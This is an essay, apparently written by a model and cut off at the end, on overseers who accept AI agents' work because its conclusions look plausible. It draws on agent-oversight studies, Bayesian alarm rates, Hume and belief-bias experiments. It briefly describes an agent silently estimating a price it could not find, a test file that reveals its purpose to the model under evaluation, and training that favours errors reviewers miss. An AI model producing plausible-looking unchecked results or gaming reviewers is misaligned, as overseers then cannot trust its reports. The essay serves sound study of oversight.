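# Overseers who judge AI work by how plausible its conclusions are

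## Two ways to check a piece of work

Many people who use AI systems for serious work decide whether to accept each piece of it by looking at the conclusion. If the answer looks about right, they accept it, and if it looks odd, they look again or reject it. Following the argument is slower, and they do it less often. How safe this habit is depends on how often the AI's wrong answers look wrong and its correct answers look right, and neither is guaranteed.

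Most of these systems are language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to work as assistants that answer questions, write code and analyse data. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, opening web pages or running programs as it goes. The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept the agent's work.

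In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm ask an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans to visit four times in a year. The agent has to find the prices on the web, multiply the cost of the family's daily tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. It returns a dollar amount and a trace, which is a log of the steps it took.

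Of twelve completed attempts, ten ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, found in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. The error is hard to see in the final amount, because a guess that is five dollars off on a child's day ticket changes the yearly saving by twenty dollars, which still leaves a plausible total for a family pass. To catch it, somebody has to open the trace and find the line about the youth price. Across the study's tasks, four participants concentrated on the final result instead of the trace, and four others looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or incorrect.

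These reviewers did a conclusion check, which judges work by whether the result fits what the overseer already believes. A reasoning check judges work by following the steps that lead to the result. Here that means asking where each price came from, whether the two-year-old needs a ticket, and whether the family qualifies for a resident's rate (the agent assumed the family did not, and only two participants noticed). Plausibility is how likely a conclusion seems to the overseer before looking at the argument for it, so it depends on the overseer as much as on the result. For example, a parent who bought aquarium tickets last month has a much better idea of the right figure than someone who has never been.

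People can easily believe they are doing a reasoning check when they aren't. In a follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people completed tasks to review, with different summaries of the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of the steps judged it correctly 39% of the time. People who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did so 65% of the time. The tasks differed between the two designs, so the size of the gap means little. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable or logical. They had judged the outline of the method by its plausibility, much as they might judge a number, and had not checked the step that contained the error.

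### The four cases

A result is correct or wrong, and it looks plausible or implausible to the person checking it. So an overseer who relies only on a conclusion check faces one of four cases.

| | Looks plausible | Looks implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The overseer accepts good work | The overseer doubts good work |
| **Wrong** | The overseer accepts an error | The overseer notices an error |

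A result that is both correct and plausible is easy to judge. If an assistant correctly adds up a year of electricity bills and the total is close to last year's, the householder rightly accepts it.

A researcher's blog post, *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025), gives good examples of wrong results that look implausible. In one, two language systems got identical scores in an evaluation. This surprised the researchers enough to investigate, and they found a software bug in the way they had prepared the outputs. In another, a student reported that a simple model had scored 100% on a difficult task, probably because of data contamination, meaning that the model had already been exposed to the test answers. Most academics don't have time to check everything in an experiment, but they can find many of the faults by spending an hour or two looking for oddities. A conclusion check works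 well on cases like these and on the electricity bill, and it takes almost no effort.

Suppose an assistant tells a teacher that in a class of 23 pupils, the chance of two sharing a birthday is slightly better than one half. This is correct, but most people at first expect a much lower chance because 23 is small compared with 365. A teacher who goes by instinct will reject the answer. Checking the steps takes a minute and shows why the chance is so high, since 23 pupils make 253 different pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match.

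The aquarium sum falls into the remaining category, work that is wrong but plausible. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes another example, in which a hiring manager with hundreds of applications asks an AI system to summarise and rank the candidates. If a summary includes a qualification that was never in the application, the manager has no reason to check the original, because "nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." Such errors also lead overseers to overestimate how well their checking works. The manager remembers catching the absurd summaries but doesn't know about the plausible errors that got through.

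The usefulness of a conclusion check therefore depends on what share of wrong results look implausible and what share of correct results do.

### Why overseers look at the conclusion first

The obvious reason overseers take this shortcut is to save time. Most participants in the aquarium study complained that the trace was verbose or repetitive. Stein points out that verifying an AI's output can easily take longer than generating it, and regards the shortcut as an efficient but unreliable response.

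The shortcut even influences which work people delegate. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks whose correctness they could, in one person's words, "relatively easily sniff-check". More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. It seems sensible to keep a quick check for the tasks where it works. But the same employees were also using Claude outside their own expertise, where they were less able to sniff-check the results. One security engineer described a proposed solution as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

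The volume of AI work makes the problem worse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review them, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. A retrospective run showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site. Mathematicians have a similar complaint. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), from Proofs and Prompts, belongs to a series of posts that starts from the observation that AI has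 made papers easy to produce while they remain laborious to referee.

Sometimes the overseer cannot follow the steps, however much time there is. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that oversight is easy only where a quick test exists. A student can substitute a claimed solution back into its equation and see whether it balances. (That test also examines the conclusion, but it doesn't depend on what the student finds believable, so it is not a conclusion check in the sense used here.) No such test exists for whether a growth process calls for an exponential or a logistic model, or for whether a step in a proof is valid or merely sounds valid. Judging those takes about as much competence as doing the work unaided, and often more, since avoiding a plausible error is easier than spotting one. People without that competence still judge, but they may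 use other cues. For example, undergraduates deciding whether a purported proof proves its theorem may go by format, symbols and apparent authority.

Some people do read the steps. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about a hundred Boston University students at the start and end of a semester on how they checked AI answers. At the start, 34 described tracing the AI's steps and 25 described solving the problem again themselves. By the end, tracing had fallen to 26 and re-solving had risen to 30. Answers that described only minimal or conditional checking rose from 5 to 12, while the share of students who had never used AI for the course fell from 33% to 6%. These are self-reports, which language models sorted into categories, and the shifts are small. Still, checking did not keep pace with use, even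 though students have more reason than most people to work through the steps, since they are taking the course to learn them.

### Veto and trigger

An overseer who finds a conclusion implausible can respond in two ways. They can treat the implausibility as a veto and reject the work, or treat it as a trigger to check the reasoning and then judge the work by the result of that check.

In the birthday problem, a teacher using a veto rejects a correct answer, while a teacher using a trigger spends a minute counting pairs. A trigger can also be the better choice when the result is wrong. The researchers with the two identical scores found the bug because they treated the oddity as a reason to look. If they had discarded the evaluation and run another one, the bug would still have been there.

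*VArify* (2026), a system for checking AI answers in food science, is designed for "progressive verification", in which users start with an overview of the evidence and open the detail only where they find discrepancies or have doubts. The four participants in the aquarium study who looked more closely only after something seemed wrong followed the same procedure unprompted.

However, a trigger helps only if the overseer then checks the reasoning well. The three people who spotted the estimated youth price were right to be suspicious but still did not reach the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to "just trust it". An overseer who cannot or will not check the reasoning is back to accepting or rejecting the result on instinct. A trigger makes false alarms less harmful, but it does not help catch wrong results that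 look ordinary, because they do not set it off.

### Why the problem is pressing in 2026

Models now produce results that few people can check step by step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, of which 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, still treats human understanding of the ideas in them as a matter of "if and when". DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who are hostile to the release, expect in *The Industrialization of Noise* that limited human attention will fail to keep up.

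Looking at the conclusion helps less when checking a proof than when checking a sum. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and contrasts them with short-answer mathematics, because the correctness of a full proof is hard to establish without expert review. A short answer can look too big or too small, but the conclusion of a proof is the statement the model was asked to prove, so it reads the same whether or not the proof works.

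Mathematics has computer proof checkers, but much other work, including AI safety research, has nothing like them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that safety research is full of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect AI agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for deceptive behaviour and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who looks at the results would see nothing strange. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect that agents will eventually produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate at all.

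An overseer's verdicts can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, developers score each of a model's outputs and adjust the model so that outputs with a high score, or reward, become more likely. An OpenAI researcher described this to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour until the good becomes more frequent, but "good" here means whatever earns a high score. If the person scoring the outputs judges them by how plausible their conclusions look, training favours plausible-looking conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the surviving errors to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

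Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a more capable system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindTheFlaws* that these methods are needed because solutions become harder to verify as models tackle more complex problems. One approach is to break a task that nobody can judge as a whole into parts that someone can judge. Another is to have models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing versions will be enough for large bodies of AI research, where many findings share assumptions and come from the same model, and so may all be wrong together.

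## When an implausible conclusion is evidence of error

An overseer who distrusts a result because it looks wrong is treating its implausibility as evidence. A result is flagged if it looks implausible to the overseer, and passes otherwise. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of this evidence from three quantities. The system's accuracy, a, is the share of its results that are correct. The detection rate, d, is the share of its wrong results that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate, h, is the share of its correct results that are flagged.

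### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system hands over a large batch of results. A share 1 − a of them are wrong, and a fraction d of those look implausible, so results that are both wrong and flagged make up (1 − a)d of the batch. Results that are correct but flagged anyway make up ah. Dividing the wrong flagged results by all the flagged results gives the chance that a flagged result is wrong:

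P(wrong | flagged) = (1 − a)d / [(1 − a)d + ah]

The fractions that pass are 1 − d of the wrong results and 1 − h of the correct ones, so the chance that a passed result is wrong is:

P(wrong | passed) = (1 − a)(1 − d) / [(1 − a)(1 − d) + a(1 − h)]

The formula for flagged work is easier to read as odds. Before looking at a result, the overseer should give odds of (1 − a) to a that it is wrong. After an alarm, the odds of error become:

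[(1 − a) / a] × [d / h]

An alarm multiplies the odds of error by d/h, where d is the share of errors the overseer flags and h is the share of correct results they flag. The detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. If an overseer flags 90% of errors and 90% of correct results, the ratio is 1, and their alarms are no more informative than flagging results at random.

### A useful alarm and a useless one

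Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and its overseer knows the subject well. To the overseer, 60% of the assistant's wrong results and 5% of its correct ones look implausible. In 1,000 results, the overseer flags 120 of the 200 wrong ones and 40 of the 800 correct ones, so 75% of the flagged results are wrong. Of the 840 that pass, 80 are wrong, or 9.5%. Rejecting every flagged result would therefore cut the error rate among accepted results by more than half, but would also discard 40 correct results.

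Suppose a better assistant is right 95% of the time, on work that the overseer understands less well. Only 20% of its errors look implausible, as do 15% of its correct results. In 2,000 results there are 100 errors and 1,900 correct results. The overseer flags 20 of the errors and 285 of the correct results, so 6.6% of the flagged work is wrong, compared with 5% of all the work. Of the 1,695 results that pass, 80 are wrong, or 4.7%. If the overseer vetoed everything flagged, it would reject 285 correct results and catch only 20 of the 100 errors.

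The table adds a variant in which d falls to 0.10 and the other numbers stay the same.

| | a = 0.80, d = 0.60, h = 0.05 | a = 0.95, d = 0.20, h = 0.15 | a = 0.95, d = 0.10, h = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/h | 12 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Share of results flagged | 16% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Flagged work that is wrong | 75% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Passed work that is wrong | 9.5% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Errors that pass | 40% | 80% | 90% |

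These numbers are invented. The share of flagged results hardly changes from one column to the next, with roughly one result in six or seven looking wrong in all three. The overseer therefore can't tell from the experience of checking that the flags have become worthless as evidence of error. To find that out, the overseer would have to estimate d and h with a check that does not rely on the conclusion.

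Higher accuracy can make a veto counterproductive even if the overseer's judgement doesn't get worse. A flagged result is more likely wrong than right only if d/h is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If the overseer kept the ratio of 12 but moved to the 95% assistant, only 39% of flagged results would be wrong, and a veto would discard more good work than bad. Flags would still be useful as a trigger for checking the steps, because those checks would find an error about two times in five, compared with one time in twenty for results picked at random. At a ratio of 1.33, most of that advantage is gone, and the overseer has to check about 15 flagged results to find one error.

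When d is smaller than h, as in the last column, an odd-looking conclusion is mild evidence that the work is correct. An overseer with time to check only a few results should then choose ordinary-looking ones. I doubt anyone would find this easy, because it means checking results that arouse no suspicion while accepting ones that do.

Adding overseers helps less than it might seem. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models a group of critics, each with a sensitivity (d) and a false-positive rate (h), and derives the errors that survive a round of checking and the false alarms that someone must then review. If two critics with d = 0.20 and h = 0.15 judge independently, and one objection is enough to flag a result, they flag 36% of the errors and 28% of the correct results. The ratio of these two rates is 1.30, down from 1.33 for a single critic. Requiring both critics to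 object raises the ratio to 1.8 but catches only 4% of the errors. Colleagues with the same training also tend to find the same things odd, which makes a second opinion even less useful.

### Why better systems weaken the check

Both d and h depend on the overseer as well as the system. As a system becomes more capable relative to its overseer, d tends to fall and h tends to rise.

Part of the fall in d comes from AI becoming more accurate. The 80% assistant makes 200 errors per 1,000 results, and 120 of them look implausible. Suppose its developers teach it to recheck any answer that looks odd, and it corrects 100 of those 120. It now makes 100 errors, of which 20 look implausible and 80 look ordinary. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and d falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The assistant has only learned to run the overseer's check before the overseer does, which involves no deception. But all 80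 ordinary-looking errors remain, and if h stays at 0.05, the error rate in passed work falls only from 9.5% to 8.6%. Training a model on the overseer's verdicts can push d down further.

The false-alarm rate rises because overseers' expectations come from what they already know. When a system no better than its overseer is correct, its answer is usually one the overseer could have produced, so it looks right. A system with more knowledge will sometimes be correct where the overseer is mistaken, and those answers look wrong. If the system repeats one of the overseer's misconceptions, however, the error looks right. A language model that no longer repeats some popular misconceptions but has learned others from its training text could produce both kinds of result, which is one way for d to end up below h.

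In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions without seeing the right answers. The judges were less likely to catch errors in solutions written by stronger models. They were also less likely to accept correct solutions to harder problems, but how often they caught errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. GPT-4o could be no more useful as a judge than a much smaller model when the solutions came from strong models, or when the problems were very easy or very hard.

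These judges read whole solutions and were trying to check the reasoning, so their results are only an analogy for d and h. Most of the models were small, and all are old by late-2026 standards. Still, an overseer who looks only at the conclusion has less information than these judges had.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on open-ended frontier mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions step by step. All three found it easier to catch errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than errors by the other two. Gemini wrongly rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 instead labelled the great majority of steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. Human overseers can fail in the same way. After seeing a system be right many times, they may stop finding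 anything it produces implausible, in which case h falls along with d and the errors go unnoticed.

There is also a limit to how well an overseer can do, however closely they look. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* cites Le Cam's bound, a statistical result that limits the performance of any yes-or-no checker according to how much valid and invalid claims differ. For a conclusion check, this means that d − h cannot exceed the total variation distance between correct and wrong conclusions as the overseer sees them, which is roughly how much the two distributions fail to overlap. If a system's wrong conclusions look just like its correct ones, the overseer can only tell them apart with evidence other than the conclusions themselves.

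### What a veto throws away

An overseer who rejects results for being implausible discards the correct results they would have learned the most from. In information theory, learning that a result is true provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability the overseer gave it beforehand. Confirming something they thought 90% likely gives them 0.15 bits, while learning that something they thought 1% likely is true gives them 6.6 bits, over forty times as much.

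The overseer also keeps the mistaken belief, which causes the next false alarm. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, describes a gambler who thinks that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. In a probability class he learns the principle that independent tosses of a fair coin all have the same chance of landing heads, which contradicts many of his judgements about particular runs. The rational response may well be to keep the principle and give up the judgements. If he rejects the principle because it contradicts them, he will go on misjudging runs, and correct forecasts of the next toss will look wrong to him.

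Accepting an implausible result that turns out to be false can do just as much damage, because the overseer gives up a true belief. Surprising results are therefore worth checking before the overseer accepts them, provided that ordinary-looking results still get checked too. Neglecting those is the danger of selective scrutiny.

### Hume and incredible testimony

There is still a respectable case for rejecting an argument because its conclusion is implausible. An overseer who cannot follow an AI system's argument has to treat its conclusion as testimony. The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a way to judge incredible testimony in *Of Miracles* (1748). If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, Hume considers whether it is more probable that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

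In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) credits Hume with implicitly identifying what psychologists now call the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging a report of it. Millican's example is a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people take it, 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition test positive, but so do 999,999 people who don't. Only about one in a thousand positive results is correct, so a doctor has good reason to doubt a positive result just because the condition is so rare.

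The strongest argument for judging AI work by how plausible its conclusions are is that a system that is right 99.9% of the time overall can still be wrong nearly every time it reports something rare enough. Hume's critic Richard Price denied this. He argued that if a witness is right nine times in ten, every event they report has a nine-in-ten probability of being true.

Price had a better objection, which concerned lotteries. In Millican's version, a newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and the clerk who takes it down gets it right 99% of the time. A ticket holder who sees their number in the paper should be 99% confident that they have won, because a clerk who made a mistake could have written down any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance of an error producing this particular one is tiny. On a literal reading of Hume, the ticket holder should instead assume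 a mistake, because the chance of a clerical error is 1% and the chance that any particular ticket won is only 0.1%.

Millican therefore revises the maxim so that the overseer compares the improbability of the event with the chance of a false report of that very event. This amounts to the d/h ratio for a single conclusion, c. If the system is as good at finding surprising truths as ordinary ones, the odds that it is wrong are:

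[(1 − a) / a] × [P(c | wrong) / P(c | correct)]

The numerator of the second fraction, P(c | wrong), is the chance that work containing an error would reach this particular conclusion. It helps explain why researchers are right to distrust a simple model that scores 100% on a difficult task. Contaminated data can easily produce a perfect score, so false reports of that result are common.

The denominator, P(c | correct), is the probability the overseer gave to c being the true answer before seeing the work. If that probability is a hundred times too low, the odds of error come out a hundred times too high. In the genetic test, the one-in-a-million figure comes from counting cases, but an overseer's sense that a result is absurd is rarely based on comparable evidence.

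Hume's own example of an Indian prince shows how this can go wrong. The prince had never been anywhere cold and refused to believe the first reports of frost, which were true. Hume maintains that the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid. But in a footnote Hume concedes that people in Sumatra, who have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, "cannot reasonably be positive" about what would happen there. The prince's experience was extensive and completely consistent, but it was all of warm climates. An expert judging AI results outside the range of their own work is in much the same position.

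A prior of zero is worse still, because no evidence can raise it. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, considers whether Hume's "proof" from uniform experience amounts to giving miracles a probability of zero, and objects that scientific practice would make no sense if probabilities were assigned this way. Physicists, for example, spend a lot of time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has observed.

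Hume recommended different responses to different incredible reports. If authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers from everywhere brought back the same account, Hume thought that philosophers should accept it and look for the cause. If historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, he would accept the public events around her death but conclude that she had faked it. He thought sensible people could veto reports of miracles in support of a new religion, without looking any further, because such reports had so often been fraudulent. The agreement about the darkness is strong evidence because it comes from many separate sources. Agreement among a thousand runs of one AI model would be much closer to the testimony of a single witness.

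### Moore and the doubtful premise

Hume's argument concerns reports, but the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1962) shows in *Proof of an External World* that a similar approach works against arguments. Moore claims to prove that external objects exist by holding up his two hands, and he insists that he knows the hands are there even though he cannot prove it. In a companion essay, *Four Forms of Scepticism*, he responds to Bertrand Russell's view that nobody can know for certain that the thing in front of them is a pencil. Moore identifies four assumptions behind this view and says he is more certain that this is a pencil than that any one of the four is true.

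If a set of premises entails a conclusion, the premises can all be true only if the conclusion is true, so together they cannot be more probable than the conclusion. An overseer who gives the conclusion a probability of 1% must think it at least 99% likely that some premise is false, even without knowing which one. If there are four premises, the overseer must give at least one of them a 24.75% or greater chance of being false. A mathematician can reject a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the line that divides by zero.

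An implausible conclusion is more likely to result from an error when the argument is long, because any of its steps could be wrong. If an AI system's argument has 30 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. An overseer with good grounds for disbelieving the conclusion can therefore suspect an error without supposing that anything unusual has happened.

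Moore's disbelief also led him to look for the faulty premise. He agreed with three of the assumptions and disputed the fourth, that beliefs based on analogy or induction can never be certain.

The weak point is the overseer's confidence that the conclusion is false. Moore ends by asking "how on earth" anyone is to decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of. Rinard replies with a case in which first impressions of which claim is more certain are wrong. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections have the same size exactly when their members can be paired one to one. But mathematicians keep the pairing rule and reject the seemingly obvious claim, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on without end.

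Rinard then asks what "more plausible" could mean in Moore's defence. If it means more believable at first sight, the example of the even numbers shows that the more plausible claim can be the one to give up. If it means more believable after careful reflection, the overseer has to study the premises, which turns the conclusion check into a reasoning check. If it means actually more worthy of belief, the rule restates the view it was supposed to support. A conclusion check relies on plausibility at first sight, so the first objection applies directly to it.

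Moore's method can also protect almost any belief that somebody holds firmly enough. Special relativity contradicts the common-sense idea that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is measuring. As Rinard explains, a rival theory makes all the same predictions and keeps absolute simultaneity, but it adds a fact that no experiment can detect. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler. Someone determined to keep the common-sense idea could give up the preference for simplicity instead, and no observation would prove them wrong.

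The pencil is a good case for Moore because people constantly test beliefs about nearby objects and quickly find out when they are mistaken. Most people have never tested their belief about how many pupils it takes for two to share a birthday. That belief can feel just as secure, but only the belief about the pencil has been tested enough to justify rejecting an argument against it.

### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

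Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a defence that does not require the conclusion to look strange. They discuss scientific reports that give a very low probability to a catastrophe. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound, and the reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then:

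P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall risk estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

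A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and serious flaws do not always lead to retraction. They also cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription.

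One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. It used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. People would observe a surviving Earth even in a universe where most planets had been destroyed. The accelerator ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. They corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

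Checking the conclusion would not have helped catch that error. The claim that the accelerator was safe was unlikely to make a physicist suspicious, and it still held after the error was corrected. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing how confident a conclusion is with how reliable arguments of that sort usually are. An overseer can do this for an AI system's work even when the result seems plausible. If a system's arguments fail one time in a hundred and it claims to have shown that a design has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, that claim is far more precise than the system's record can support.

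The defence is less useful for conclusions that are only moderately surprising. Ord and colleagues accept that in general a flaw could just as well mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. They correct upwards only because they consider extremely low estimates, which can't be too high by much. For extremely high estimates, the same reasoning leads to a downward correction. If a report puts a risk at 10%, allowing for a small chance of error barely changes the estimate.

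The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they see no basis for assuming a figure that low without a further argument. An overseer who falls back on prior belief because an AI system's argument might be wrong is also estimating this term, and a flaw in the argument doesn't make that belief better founded.

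## How belief in a conclusion changes the checking: reasoning experiments and peer review

A trigger is only as useful as the reasoning check that follows it, and the person doing that check usually knows the conclusion already. People tend to call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. An overseer with a strong enough bias could read every step, accept a plausible but wrong conclusion, reject a surprising but correct one, and still honestly report having checked the reasoning both times.

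### Cheap cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students at Plymouth Polytechnic to judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One pair of premises was "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". It follows that some cigarettes, the inexpensive ones, are not addictive, but few people believe this conclusion. Another conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is plainly true but does not follow. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises could both be true and this conclusion would be false.

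In the first experiment, 24 students each judged four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusion. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles. The instructions told students to treat everything in the passage as true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Evans and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with some design changes. The table gives the share of conclusions that students accepted.

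| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted the believable conclusion when it followed from the premises, and 22 accepted it when it didn't. Their acceptance of a believable conclusion was therefore unrelated to whether the argument was valid. They were much better at distinguishing valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, with 11 accepting the valid argument and 2 the invalid one. But 13 of the 24 still rejected the valid argument, even though they could see both premises and had been told to assume they were true.

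The later experiments addressed possible flaws in the first. In Experiment 2 the researchers varied the order of the terms in the conclusion, gave some students the bare premises without the article, and asked some to think aloud. The pattern was much the same in every group. In Experiment 3 they stressed, and then repeated, that students should accept only what followed logically. In both experiments, students could partly tell valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, so their complete failure to do so in Experiment 1 may be partly due to its small sample. But about two thirds of the students still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When belief and logic pointed to different answers, students were right 27% of the time in the first experiment, 48% in the second and 43% in the third, which is no better than guessing.

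The invalid argument with a believable conclusion is like AI work that contains an error but looks ordinary, and the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion is like correct work that looks wrong. The match is not exact, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. The one about addictive things does, so a student who accepts it is relying on a worthless reason for a true belief. That does little harm when everyone already knows the conclusion is true, but an overseer often has no evidence for a result apart from the argument.

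### Why believable arguments get through

Evans and colleagues first considered selective scrutiny, the idea that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. This would explain why validity made so little difference to the believable arguments and so much to the others. Of the possible explanations, it ought to worry an overseer most, because it means nobody is looking for errors in arguments with plausible conclusions.

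Evans and colleagues came to doubt that disbelieving a conclusion sends people back to check the premises, based on what students said while thinking aloud. Some students mentioned only the conclusion, some began with the conclusion and went back to the premises, and some began with the premises. If disbelief prompted checking, students should have gone back to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so in 31% of those cases and in 27% of the cases with believable conclusions, a difference far too small to account for the results.

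Students who began with the premises were doing something close to a reasoning check, and they did show the least belief bias. But they still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Among students who mentioned only the conclusion, the figures were 73% and 70%. Following the steps helped a lot with surprising conclusions and rather less with ordinary ones. (What people say aloud is an imperfect guide to what they attend to, and Evans and colleagues thought that some of the remarks were rationalisations.)

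They preferred two other explanations and could not decide between them. One is that the believable conclusions were very believable, while the unbelievable ones were only moderately unbelievable, so belief may have had a stronger effect on judgments of the believable ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, a separate group of people gave the claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes an average of 6.25, and the claim that some cigarettes are not addictive 2.81, about one point below the middle of the scale.

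The other explanation, which psychologists call misinterpreted necessity, is that people don't fully grasp what "necessarily follows" means. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor contradict the claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes. A student who finds no contradiction may judge the claim by what they already believe. This explanation fits the responses to invalid arguments well, but it doesn't explain why so many students rejected valid arguments, where the premises do prove the conclusion.

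Another explanation comes from the theory of mental models, which Oakhill and Johnson-Laird applied to belief bias in 1985. On this account, people imagine a situation that fits the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in it. A student might picture some cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive and some expensive drugs that are. In that picture, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The student has reasoned about the premises, but stops too early because they already believe this conclusion. If they had found it hard to believe, they would have looked for another picture, and might have found one where the conclusion is false because expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things.

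Somebody might realistically review an AI agent's analysis this way. The reviewer thinks of a case, finds that the method works on it and that the answer looks right, and moves on. They have checked the reasoning, in a sense, and would say so if asked.

### Checking less or demanding less

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) challenged all of these accounts. They argued that believing a conclusion makes people more willing to say "valid" but doesn't affect how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The older analyses had subtracted one acceptance rate from another, which can make a change in willingness look like a change in accuracy.

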